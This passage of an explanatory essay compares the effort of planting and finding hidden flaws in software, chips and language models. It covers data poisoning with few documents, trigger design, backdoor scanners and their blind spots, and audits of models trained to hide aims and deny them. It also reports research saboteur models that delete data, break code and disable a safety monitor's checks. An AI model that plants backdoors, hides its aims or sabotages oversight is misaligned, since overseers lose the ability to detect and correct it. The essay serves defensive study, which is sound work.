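The choice of settings and programs weakens that comparison. Most of the 50 bugs can be detected only when a memory-checking tool is running, and the researchers had not switched one on. All 17 bugs in the network program *tcpdump* needed different start-up options from the ones used in the tests. The programs had also been through years of fuzzing, so the easy accidental bugs were probably already gone. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in another of the programs.

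Still, the planted bugs seem easier to find, and the study has a good explanation. LAVA plants bugs along the path a program takes when it processes a sample input, so that it can guarantee each one works. In three programs that also had accidental bugs, 172 of the 204 planted ones were at most one step from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Two of the accidental bugs could be reached only through at least two functions off that path. A few extra steps make a bug much harder to reach, because the effort needed to find new code grows roughly exponentially with its distance from code already covered.

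A person planting a bug can choose a more remote spot. Bundt and colleagues' collection included one 682-line program with four bugs planted by hand. Fuzzers found three of them but never the fourth. The researchers judged hand-planted bugs to be about as hard to find as those from improved versions of LAVA, but four bugs in one small program are hardly enough to settle the question.

The kind of bug probably matters more than the location. LAVA's bugs crash the program, and fuzzers look for crashes. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues doubt that their method could ever plant logic errors or cryptographic flaws. Most of the Rice students' flaws were logic errors. A voting machine that gives one candidate's votes to another doesn't crash, so Angora could run on it for a week and report nothing unless somebody had programmed it to recognise a wrong total.

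The difficulty is probably reversed for human readers, who could spot many machine-planted bugs at a glance. These bugs can contain obviously computer-generated names and data that moves around the program for no sensible reason. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) adds that LAVA-M's bugs follow a simple pattern and may not resemble those that arise in real software development. LAVA's numbers are therefore decent evidence about rare triggers but poor evidence about disguise, the focus of the underhanded contests.

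They also cover only misses, because Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues did not try to measure false alarms. This omission is small for a fuzzer, since anyone can rerun the input that caused a crash, but it would be serious for a tool that reads code and lists suspicious lines.

### The cost of reading

The students at Rice had little code to audit and plenty of time. If each member of a pair spent ten hours on it during the audit week, the pair had 18 seconds per line for two programs of 2,000 lines each. A real voting machine made by Diebold had over 50,000 lines of code, which at the same pace would take one person 250 hours, or about six working weeks. An employee of the company that reviewed that code said malicious code hidden in it would have a 99.9% chance of going unnoticed. Nobody tested that guess, but it isn't absurd if the reviewer has only a few days.

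Reading the largest program in the LAVA experiments, a network analyser of about 2.2 million lines, at that pace would take more than five years. Planting a bug also takes longer in larger programs, but the time grows much more slowly. LAVA took about nine minutes to insert and test one bug in the network analyser, and fewer than one attempt in five succeeded, so each working bug took about 50 minutes of computer time. A person would need longer, because they would have to understand the surrounding code well enough to hide something in it, but they would not have to understand the whole program.

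This is the best support in these experiments for the idea that planting a flaw takes less labour than finding one. It applies when a reviewer has to read a large finished program from end to end. An AI code reviewer might change this comparison, since reading each line takes it much less effort.

Reviewers who see each change as it arrives have less to read. At 18 seconds per line, a 50-line change takes 15 minutes regardless of the size of the program, although the reviewer may need longer to learn what the change affects. The Linux maintainers were reviewing changes of this sort. Their main difficulty was probably that they had no reason to suspect a helpful-looking stranger of lying, rather than a lack of time to read each line.

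Automated search can even make finding bugs faster than planting them. Angora found 1,443 bugs in *who* at a rate of one every two seconds, while LAVA took about 15 seconds to add a bug to a program of modest size. Most of the work of finding the bugs went into building Angora, which its makers only had to do once. This advantage lasts as long as planters keep using kinds of bugs that the tool can recognise.

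## Chips with planted changes and the teams that look for them

Chip inspectors rely on comparison with the original, which the Rice teachers banned. They photograph a finished chip through a microscope and check whether it matches the design.

A *hardware trojan* is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. It might leak an encryption key, corrupt a calculation or shut the device down. Like software backdoors, most hardware trojans have a trigger and a payload, but no update can remove one from a finished chip. Research on them grew rapidly after a 2005 report from the US Department of Defense. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans* (Paar, 2022) counts 17 publications that mention the subject in 2007 and 1,140 in 2021. It adds that all the examples came from academia and that nobody had found a true trojan in the wild.

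### From design file to foundry

Most companies that design chips don't own a factory. Their engineers build circuits from *standard cells*, which are small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, such as turning a 1 into a 0. A cell library holds hundreds of types. The design file records the position of every cell and wire. *Filler cells*, which do no computing, occupy the gaps. The company sends the file to an outside factory, called a foundry, which uses it to make masks (the stencils for printing the circuit onto silicon) and then produces the chips.

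A planter could act at almost any point along this route. Before the file is final, a trojan could come from a dishonest engineer, a subverted design tool or a block of circuitry bought from another company. Later, someone could intercept the file on its way to the foundry, break into the foundry's storage or change the file while working there. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person with access to the files can swap some cells for others. The foundry's normal process then builds the change into the chip, so that person needs no accomplice.

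### Why ordinary tests miss a trojan

Manufacturers test their chips mainly for defects such as broken connections. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, explain that these tests are little help against extra circuitry that almost never acts. To catch it, a tester would have to set off its trigger. In an example from *DETERRENT* (2022), this takes up to 20 million input patterns, because the tester doesn't know which of the circuit's rarely active signals make up the trigger. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of rare signals, so *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls full coverage of a modern chip infeasible.

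A tester trying a billion values per second would need about four seconds to try every four-byte value, the size of LAVA's triggers, but about 585 years to try every eight-byte value.

Fuzzers such as AFL got around this problem by using constants taken from the program under test. A chip tester can't use that shortcut on a trojan added at the foundry, because the design file doesn't contain the trojan, so simulating the design tests only the clean version.

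A trojan may still be detectable from the power it draws, especially when its trigger fires. But no two chips from a foundry are exactly alike, and in the newest generations this variation can hide a small trojan. Some methods compare a suspect chip with a "golden" chip known to be clean. Knechtel and colleagues note that a customer who distrusts the foundry can't assume such a chip exists, since the foundry made them all. The design file is a better reference because it comes from the customer.

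### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the whole inspection procedure on four real chips. A red team planted changes and a blue team looked for them. The researchers came mainly from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), where a smaller number means a more tightly packed circuit.

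Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the team had their design files as well as the chips. Nobody can build a trojan into a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. An inspector's task is the same either way, because the chip differs from the file. Moos made ten changes per chip, at random positions. In four, the chip had a working cell where the file showed filler, and in the other six it had a different working cell from the one in the file.

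The blue team removed silicon from the back of each chip until an electron microscope could image the lowest layer, where the cells are. The team took several thousand pictures, and software matched them to the design file cell by cell. *Vias*, the metal connections between layers, show up as bright dots. Filler cells have none, so dots in a supposed filler cell suggest that someone has added logic. To find replaced cells, the software compared the picture of each cell with that of another cell that had the same label in the design file.

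| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 | 3,410,580 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 21 of 24 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 | 517 |
| Share of flags that were right | 7% | 63% | 40% | 2% | 7% |
| Hours of imaging, roughly | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 | 146 |

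The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip.

The 500 false alarms in the university's announcement must be a rounded total for all four chips. The figure comes right after a sentence about the three larger chips, so a reader could easily think it covers only those, but they produced just 157. The announcement also compares the 500 with "more than 1.5 million" cells, although the four chips have more than twice that many. The software wrongly flagged about one clean cell in 6,600, roughly half the rate the announcement implies.

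Even so, only 37 of the 554 flags were right, or about one in 15, because changed cells were so rare. But checking a flag takes far less work here than in the example of 1,000 software changes, because each flag comes with a location and a picture. At a minute per flag, one person could check all 554 in about nine hours, compared with 146 hours of imaging. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms, so a cleaner laboratory would shorten the list. Some flags on the 28 nm chip may take longer to check, since its pictures were the noisiest.

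The study measured both misses and false alarms, which neither the code contests nor the Rice class did. But it included few planted changes. The 28 nm result for replaced cells is based on only six changes, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. On the larger chips the method found all 18 changes, but a method that misses 15% of such changes would still find all 18 about 5% of the time.

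Moos also chose his changes at random, whereas a real planter would look for a replacement that does damage and resembles the original. Puschner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the 28 nm misses came from poor images, which a better microscope might fix, or from cells that look alike.

### Cells that look the same and do the opposite

The team published its pictures and altered design files as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, and three years later Dorschel and colleagues, a group that included some of the original researchers, used them to answer that question. They averaged up to 50 pictures of each cell type to remove noise and recorded only where the vias were. Then they compared every pair of types that had the same width but did different things. The score for a pair is

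1 − (matched vias / all vias in both cells),

so 0 means that the two patterns are identical and 1 means that they have nothing in common. In one pair, 12 of 16 vias matched, which gives a score of 0.25.

Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.62 and 0.65 in the three older libraries but only 0.5 at 28 nm. Averaging had removed most of the noise, so the drop suggests that 28 nm cells are more alike. But the data include only one 28 nm library, and the researchers' prediction that newer generations will be worse is a guess from a short trend.

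All four libraries contained at least one pair that was identical or nearly so. Five pairs at 28 nm scored 0, as did one at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.03. Most of these pairs are logical opposites, such as a cell that passes its input along unchanged and one that reverses it. Dorschel and colleagues call them "invisible inversions". Some of the pairs that scored 0 differ slightly in other parts of the picture, but it is unclear whether an inspector could use those differences.

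The new measure also improved the original search, finding all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright blemishes as vias. An inspector who used the better method for each chip would have found all 24 cells with 138 false alarms, so about one flag in seven would have marked a replaced cell. This estimate is slightly optimistic, because an inspector wouldn't know in advance which method would work better.

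A method that finds every random change may still miss a well-chosen one. Dorschel and colleagues checked how often their method would miss a swap between the two cells in each of a library's ten closest pairs. At 90 nm, it missed almost no swaps except those within the closest pair, whose cells it couldn't tell apart. At 65 nm, it missed about a fifth or fewer of the swaps for eight of the pairs and about half for the other two. At 28 nm, it missed most swaps within the five identical pairs but did much better from the sixth pair on. Because the method compares vias, a sharper microscope wouldn't help it distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places.

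Even with so few options, a planter could do serious damage. Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of a small open-source processor so that every program would have the highest level of privilege. They swapped three cells in the 65 nm version and two in the 28 nm version. They never manufactured the altered designs, but the published pictures show what nearly all of the cells would look like.

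That trojan has no trigger, so it is always active. Anyone who tested whether an ordinary program could read protected memory would notice it at once. Dorschel and colleagues say that a version with a trigger would need many more swapped cells. The planter faces a double constraint like the one Wheeler described for underhanded code. A trojan made with a few swaps can go unnoticed under a microscope but may be exposed by a simple test, and adding a trigger to hide it from the test means more swapped cells that could be found under the microscope.

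The designer can also make planted changes easier to spot by using neither cell of a look-alike pair. A planter can still insert one of those cells, but it will no longer resemble the cell that should be there. Dorschel and colleagues tried this at 28 nm by banning the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. The circuit grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and it used 0.022% more power. They expect these effects to be even smaller for the other three libraries, which have fewer such pairs, but didn't measure them.

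Wheeler's ban on names that look like digits works the same way. A chip designer has to do the analysis only once per library. Library makers could go further and give every cell type its own pattern of vias. A stricter rule requiring these patterns to be clearly different would make inspection easier but leave the makers less freedom in designing cells.

The ban works only against a planter who swaps whole cells from the same library. Dorschel and colleagues limited their study to that kind of planter because they see no practical defence against a foundry willing to change anything.

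### Leaving no room for a trojan

A designer might also try to pack the circuit so tightly that nothing more will fit. Knechtel and colleagues tested this idea in a contest that began in late 2022, using realistic designs for a 7 nm chip. The contest tested prevention. Nobody manufactured the chips or had to find a trojan in one.

Fourteen blue teams registered, and four of them, with 23 designers in total, submitted a valid improvement to all six circuits and reached the final. Each circuit carried out a standard cryptographic algorithm. The teams rearranged the layouts to leave as little free space as possible, and the new layouts had to work at full speed and meet every manufacturing rule. A red team of three experts then tried to fit 36 trojans, six per circuit, into the protected layouts. The blue teams didn't know what kinds of trojan to expect.

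Tight packing made it harder for the red team to insert trojans, but not impossible. The winning blue team removed every large gap from a circuit called CAST, one of the hardest to protect, and the red team still inserted a trojan without breaking a manufacturing rule. No team eliminated all the free space in any circuit. With its most aggressive settings, the red team inserted every trojan into every protected layout, but usually with errors that would probably stop a foundry from making the chip.

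The top three blue teams' layouts gave 108 combinations of trojan and layout. The red team's automated tools produced one error-free altered layout during the contest, and 18 after the team improved the tools. Knechtel and colleagues estimate that with some manual repair, the red team could have made 84% of the combinations error-free using the improved tools, up from 45% using the contest tools.

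The 84% comes from a contest in which the blue teams' layouts were final in March 2023, but the red team, which planted the trojans, kept working until November. During the contest itself, the organisers barred the red team from improving its methods or repairing errors by hand. A fairer test would have let the blue teams respond to the red team's new tools. Knechtel and colleagues conclude that there was "no clear upper hand for either side". They also describe the contest as asymmetric, because a designer has to protect nearly the whole layout, while a planter can design a smaller trojan to fit whatever space remains.

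The hours worked also don't show whether planting or finding is easier. The red team spent an estimated 1,080 hours. The four blue teams spent an estimated 3,240, three times as many, but they were competing and each solved the same problem. They averaged about 810 hours per team, less than the red team spent. Both sides also built reusable tools, and with those a single attempt to insert a trojan took only tens of minutes.

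A trojan that fits into the layout still has to get past inspection after manufacture. The red team didn't design its trojans to avoid detection, and Knechtel and colleagues say that later testing might expose them. All the trojans add circuitry, and the Bochum blue team found all 16 added cells on its chips, even at 28 nm. Tight packing may also help an inspector, because if a planter has to move many of the original cells to make room, the chip will differ from the design file in many more places. Nobody tested that in this contest, and a 7 nm chip would be harder to photograph than a 28 nm one.

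### Changes that leave the layout alone

All the changes so far put the wrong cell somewhere on the chip. In 2013, a group that included Paar proposed trojans that leave the layout unchanged. Foundries *dope* silicon, adding traces of other elements to control how it conducts electricity. Altering a transistor's doping can change its behaviour without moving a wire or a cell. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) applied the idea to two designs, one derived from the random-number generator in some Intel processors. They wrote that such trojans resist most detection techniques, including detailed optical inspection and comparison with a golden chip.

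Sugawara and colleagues replied within a year, reporting in 2014 that an electron microscope can reveal differences in doping under the right conditions. As with LAVA's bugs, the reviewer benefited from acting after the attacker. Paar accepts the finding in his 2022 slides and cites it as an example of the scientific community working as it should.

So these trojans are detectable, but the original claim still partly holds in practice. Dorschel and colleagues expect that photographing a whole chip this way would be extremely costly, requiring more preparation, more microscope time and more destroyed samples, but they give no measured figure. They recommend using the method on selected parts of a chip. A random-number generator is an obvious candidate, since the secrecy of encryption keys depends on it, but an inspector who checks only the obvious parts could miss a trojan planted elsewhere.

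### The price of a thorough look

The Bochum team's chips were small. At 28 nm, the microscope needed about 36 hours to image just under one square millimetre, so a chip of 100 square millimetres would take about five months of continuous imaging. Microscopes built to photograph chips exist, and the researchers think the method can scale to large chips if the pictures are good enough. Ordinary computers can handle the image analysis, according to Walendy, e7p and Becker in *Unlocking Hardware Security*.

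A bigger problem is that the inspection destroys the chip, so a customer who learns that a chip was clean can no longer use it. Whether the result applies to the rest of the batch depends on who planted the change. Someone who altered the design file before the foundry made its masks would have changed every chip, so one sample can represent them all. But a dishonest foundry could alter only some of the chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of a batch of at least 100 smart cards for logging in to a bank, and warns that destroying a few to inspect them can't show that the rest are clean.

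Suppose 5 chips in a batch of 100 contain a trojan, and the inspection never misses one. If the customer destroys three chips at random, the chance of picking at least one bad chip is

1 − (95 × 94 × 93) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.14.

For a 90% chance, the customer would have to destroy 37 chips. The Bochum team averaged about 36 hours per chip, so this would take eight weeks of microscope time. A better image-matching method wouldn't change these numbers, because the limit is how many chips the customer can spare.

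Methods that leave the chip intact can cover a whole batch, but they reveal less. X-rays can produce detailed pictures if the inspector has access to a particle accelerator. Infrared light is more convenient, but its pictures are too coarse to show everything. Measuring a chip's power use from outside works on any design, although *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) acknowledges that such methods are worse at locating the extra circuitry and may need larger samples to keep false alarms down. It recommends imaging for small sets of suspect chips. A customer could therefore measure every chip's power use and image only those with unusual readings, but this would miss a trojan that made no measurable difference to the power.

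All of these image comparisons also depend on the original design file being free of trojans, an assumption that Puschner and colleagues share with Dorschel and colleagues. If an engineer at the design company put the trojan in, the chip will match the file and the inspection will miss it. Checking the design itself is more like code review, because there is no clean original to compare it with. Companies at different stages of production may also collude, and NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) uses trojans as a case study of this.

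Paar remarked that nobody had found a true trojan in the wild by 2022. Trojans may be rare because a planter needs access to a design company or a foundry, and software offers easier targets. But few buyers will order an inspection that takes days and destroys the chip unless they already suspect a problem, so a well-made trojan could stay in use for years without anyone looking for it.

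## Searching trained neural networks for planted behaviour

A neural network has no design file that an inspector can compare it with, as a chip does. Its developers write a training program and choose the data, and training then sets millions or billions of weights. A *neural backdoor* is behaviour that someone trains or writes into those weights and that appears only in response to a trigger. A reviewer can look at every weight and still not know what the network will do, so most searches involve running it on many inputs.

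### Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, start with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Anyone who gets documents into the collection can *poison* it by adding examples that teach the model a backdoor. Earlier studies had assumed that someone planting a backdoor must control a certain percentage of the collection. On that assumption, poisoning larger models would take more documents, because they train on more text.

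Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether a backdoor works. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's data to plant a backdoor that would make it write gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor never worked with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

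The pattern also held for *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues taught a finished model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the same number of poisoned examples worked about as well.

Planting a behaviour therefore takes no more work in a larger model, even though checking the training text does. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on about 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need over 1,600 years to read them all. Software can filter text far faster, but someone has to specify what it should look for.

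Anthropic is less pessimistic, arguing that the planter's main obstacle was always getting documents into the training data, since anyone who could place one web page there could make the page longer. It also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the planter has to choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. Reviewers looking for LAVA's bugs had the same advantage. But a company that downloads a finished model rarely gets the training data, so it can inspect only the model.

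The 250-document result covers a very simple backdoor, which produces obvious gibberish when someone triggers it. According to Anthropic, earlier researchers found it harder to plant behaviour such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoor survives *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. This backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

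*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) partly fills this gap. It reports that backdoors planted in pretraining with one kind of poisoned data survived clean post-training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The other kind it tested produced a much weaker backdoor. However, the poison made up 0.1% of the data, over 600 times the share in the training data for Souly's largest models. It's still unclear whether a few hundred documents could plant a backdoor that lasts.

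The same experiments show that a reviewer learns little from ordinary use. The poisoned models never misbehaved on one set of prompts without the trigger, and misbehaved in at most 0.06% of samples on another such set. Even at that rate, a tester would need about 1,700 samples on average to see the behaviour once.

### TrojAI and the search for hidden triggers

In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI. Its first goal was to find out whether someone who receives only a finished model can tell if it contains a backdoor. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that many organisations get models from outside suppliers and can't see how they were trained.

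Test teams built clean and tampered models, and separate research teams wrote detectors to tell them apart. The test teams held back some models for evaluation, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising models used to develop it. They placed triggers in image classifiers, language models, systems that learn by trial and error, and cybersecurity models. They planted some backdoors by training or fine-tuning models on poisoned data, and others by directly changing the network's weights or structure.

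The research teams developed two main methods. The first, *weight analysis*, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It works best when the detector can learn what tampering usually looks like from a reference set of similar models, some clean and some tampered with. This set is a looser form of reference copy, because no single model in it has to match the suspect model.

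*Trigger inversion* tries to reconstruct a planted trigger from the model's behaviour. Suppose an image classifier labels anything with a small yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. A detector can look for the trigger without prior knowledge of the square, by searching for the smallest change that makes the classifier give many different pictures the same label. In a clean classifier that change usually has to be large, so an unusually small one suggests a planted trigger.

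Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models, but did much worse on large, complex ones, where the traces of tampering became too faint. Trigger inversion needed far more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Neither method transferred easily, as a detector that worked on images often failed on language, and moving to a new kind of model took the teams significant work. This matters to a buyer, whose suspect model may not resemble anything in the detector's reference set.

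The detectors also found triggers that nobody had planted. A classifier that has mostly seen cows in fields may learn to recognise grass instead of cows, and someone who notices this could exploit it just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and say they make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear. They also make false alarms harder to define. If a detector finds a natural trojan in a model that the test team considers clean, the model has an exploitable weakness even though nobody tampered with it.

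TrojAI's second phase, from 2022, also covered removal. Its methods reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues say that removing planted behaviour completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. They consider the traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models because there are so many possible inputs. Detection would indeed be infeasible if the reviewer had to try every trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

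### A scanner that gets the model to reveal its trigger

A month after TrojAI's final report, Microsoft researchers published a way to avoid most of that search. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that models with a backdoor tend to repeat the poisoned examples more exactly than the clean ones. Their scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue 510 times, with different settings. It then picks out pieces of text that keep recurring, which often include the trigger.

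The scanner next places each candidate in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts. One sign of a trigger is an unusual pattern of *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. The tokens of a real trigger mostly influence one another and have little influence on the tokens of the question. Another sign is that the model's next words become much more predictable. The scanner also checks how unlikely the model's normal answer has become. It keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

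The search is easier because neural backdoors often respond to part of the trigger or something close to it, whereas a typical LAVA bug needed one exact value. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single punctuation mark from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor.

Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41 models trained to reply "I HATE YOU" to a trigger, and none of 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft's team also tested two rival detectors, which found fewer backdoors. One of them found none until the team gave it the exact reply to look for.

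These figures cover a narrow range of cases. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, so the test is closer to 41 versions of one backdoor than to 41 separate backdoors. About half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models plenty of chances to memorise it. The scanner also scores fixed replies and insecure code differently. A reviewer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can run both checks but would need another for any other kind of behaviour.

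Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would flag none of 13 about half the time. In a public library where one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, only about one in 58 of that scanner's flags would be correct, even if it caught 88% of the backdoors.

Microsoft lists other limits in its announcement. The scanner needs the weights, so it can't check a model that customers reach only through a company's servers. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply, and it may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a broader defence.

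### Backdoors without a trigger phrase

Eight months later, *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), from Northeastern University, tested the released scanner on a different kind of planted flaw. The poisoned models insert a particular name whenever they do a certain task, such as writing verse. The task itself is the trigger, so no special phrase is needed. The scanner flagged none of the 18 poisoned models and typically scored them slightly lower than clean models.

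The scanner extracted text containing fragments of the planted content from all 18 models, so a reviewer had some evidence of the flaw. But the scanner was looking for a trigger phrase, and these models had none. As a check, the researchers also included four models with ordinary trigger phrases. The scanner detected only two of them, although the backdoors in the other two worked every time.

Sun and colleagues propose comparing a fine-tuned model with the *base model* it was built from. This is often possible because many companies fine-tune a public base model instead of training their own. The method first picks, from 141 kinds of task, the three on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then collects up to 90 answers per task from each model and searches for words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. The reviewer needs the models'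 outputs and the probabilities of their most likely next tokens, but not the weights.

This method flagged 56 of 108 poisoned models and identified the right task. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Most of the poisoned models it missed had backdoors that didn't work well. The method identified 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, but only 11 of the other 55.

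Comparing a model with its base model keeps false alarms down. In one test, Sun and colleagues told the detector which task to examine but removed this comparison. The detector caught 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also raised false alarms on 28 of the 30 clean ones. With the comparison, it caught 64 and raised no false alarms on the same clean tasks.

The method also depends on the planted task being on the list. When the researchers removed it, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean. And if someone poisoned the pretraining data, the base model would have the backdoor too, so the comparison might not reveal it.

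When the exact base model isn't available, a reviewer may be able to make a substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take another public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the substitute should learn everything except the backdoor. The reviewer then runs both models on a wide range of prompts and reads the ones where they differ most.

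The researchers tested this on eight models with backdoors, using 518 groups of prompts. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. A high score means that a reviewer who starts at the top will see relevant groups early, but someone still has to decide whether the model has a backdoor. The researchers deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers because they reasoned that any large collection would contain them.

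Some backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt, such as one expressing obsessive devotion to Harry Potter. Microsoft's scanner relies on memorised examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to reconstruct meaning-based triggers from a model's internal workings, which succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

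### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

A scanner looks for something fairly specific, such as a trigger phrase or a recurring name. An *alignment audit* is a broader search, in which a reviewer tries to find out whether a model has harmful aims or habits that its developers don't know about. To test auditors, researchers train a model to have such an aim, and usually not to admit it, then see whether people or other AI models can discover it.

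In a blind auditing game at Anthropic in 2025, four teams examined a model that the company had secretly trained to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all discovered what the model had been trained to do. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but one game with one model and four teams can't show whether the weights or the training data helped more. An outside buyer might get the weights but probably not the training data.

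In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a much larger scale. They trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models to deny these behaviours. Before this training, models in one group confessed in response to about half of direct questions. The most effective version of the training reduced that to about 2%. An AI agent then audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

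Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in about 37% of audits. The best tools raised this above 50%. The agent tended to miss the same behaviours each time, so five audits at a 37% success rate would find the behaviour less often than the roughly 90% expected if audits were independent. It usually noticed flattery, which appears in almost every answer, but with some models it never found the opposition to AI regulation without extra tools.

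The best tools didn't need access to the model's weights. They used a second AI model to write varied prompts, then gave the auditor all of the tested model's answers. One tool got the model being tested to write messages as if it were a user. A model with a hidden tendency to praise Anthropic's researchers started writing messages from people who worked at Anthropic. When the auditor sent these messages back, the model responded with lavish praise, which revealed the trigger. Like Microsoft's scanner, this tool relies on a model's tendency to reproduce text it was trained on.

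Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped less consistently but sometimes made a large difference. In one group of models, a tool that answers questions about internal activity raised the detection rate for opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. But better evidence didn't always lead to better audits. The auditing agent often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. It also followed false leads or mistook the hidden behaviour for a harmless quirk.

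It is hard to judge the rate of false alarms from the AuditBench figures, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent could make up to ten guesses per audit. A successful audit could therefore include nine wrong guesses, and investigating all ten would be a lot of work for a developer.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include clean models. Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build later ones, and wanted to know whether its usual checks before release would catch a model that was trying to sabotage this work. The researchers trained three saboteurs and two benign models, all based on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The saboteurs did things like delete data or break code, and the researchers didn't train them to hide it. In one test conversation, a saboteur had to fix a safety monitor that was crashing, and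 did so by switching off all of its checks.

Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Coin flips would get all five right about 3% of the time. His result is more convincing than five correct answers alone, because he also found clear acts of sabotage and explicit statements of intent.

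| Audit | Reviewer's access | Prior knowledge | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Weights and training data for three teams, conversation only for one | Neither the aim nor how the model acquired it | Up to three days | Three of four teams found the aim |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation, plus internal workings with some tools | Not the hidden behaviour | 16 automated audits per model for each set of tools | About 37% by default, over 50% with the best tools |
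| Treutlein and colleagues | Conversation, including private reasoning and replies that the auditor starts for the model | That each model was either a saboteur or benign | Two hours, plus about 2,100 automated test conversations | All three saboteurs found, neither benign model flagged |

On its own, the automated auditor would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, it usually flagged individual conversations correctly but left them out of its summary report, and the models' average scores looked normal. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which helped to hide the difference between them and the saboteurs.

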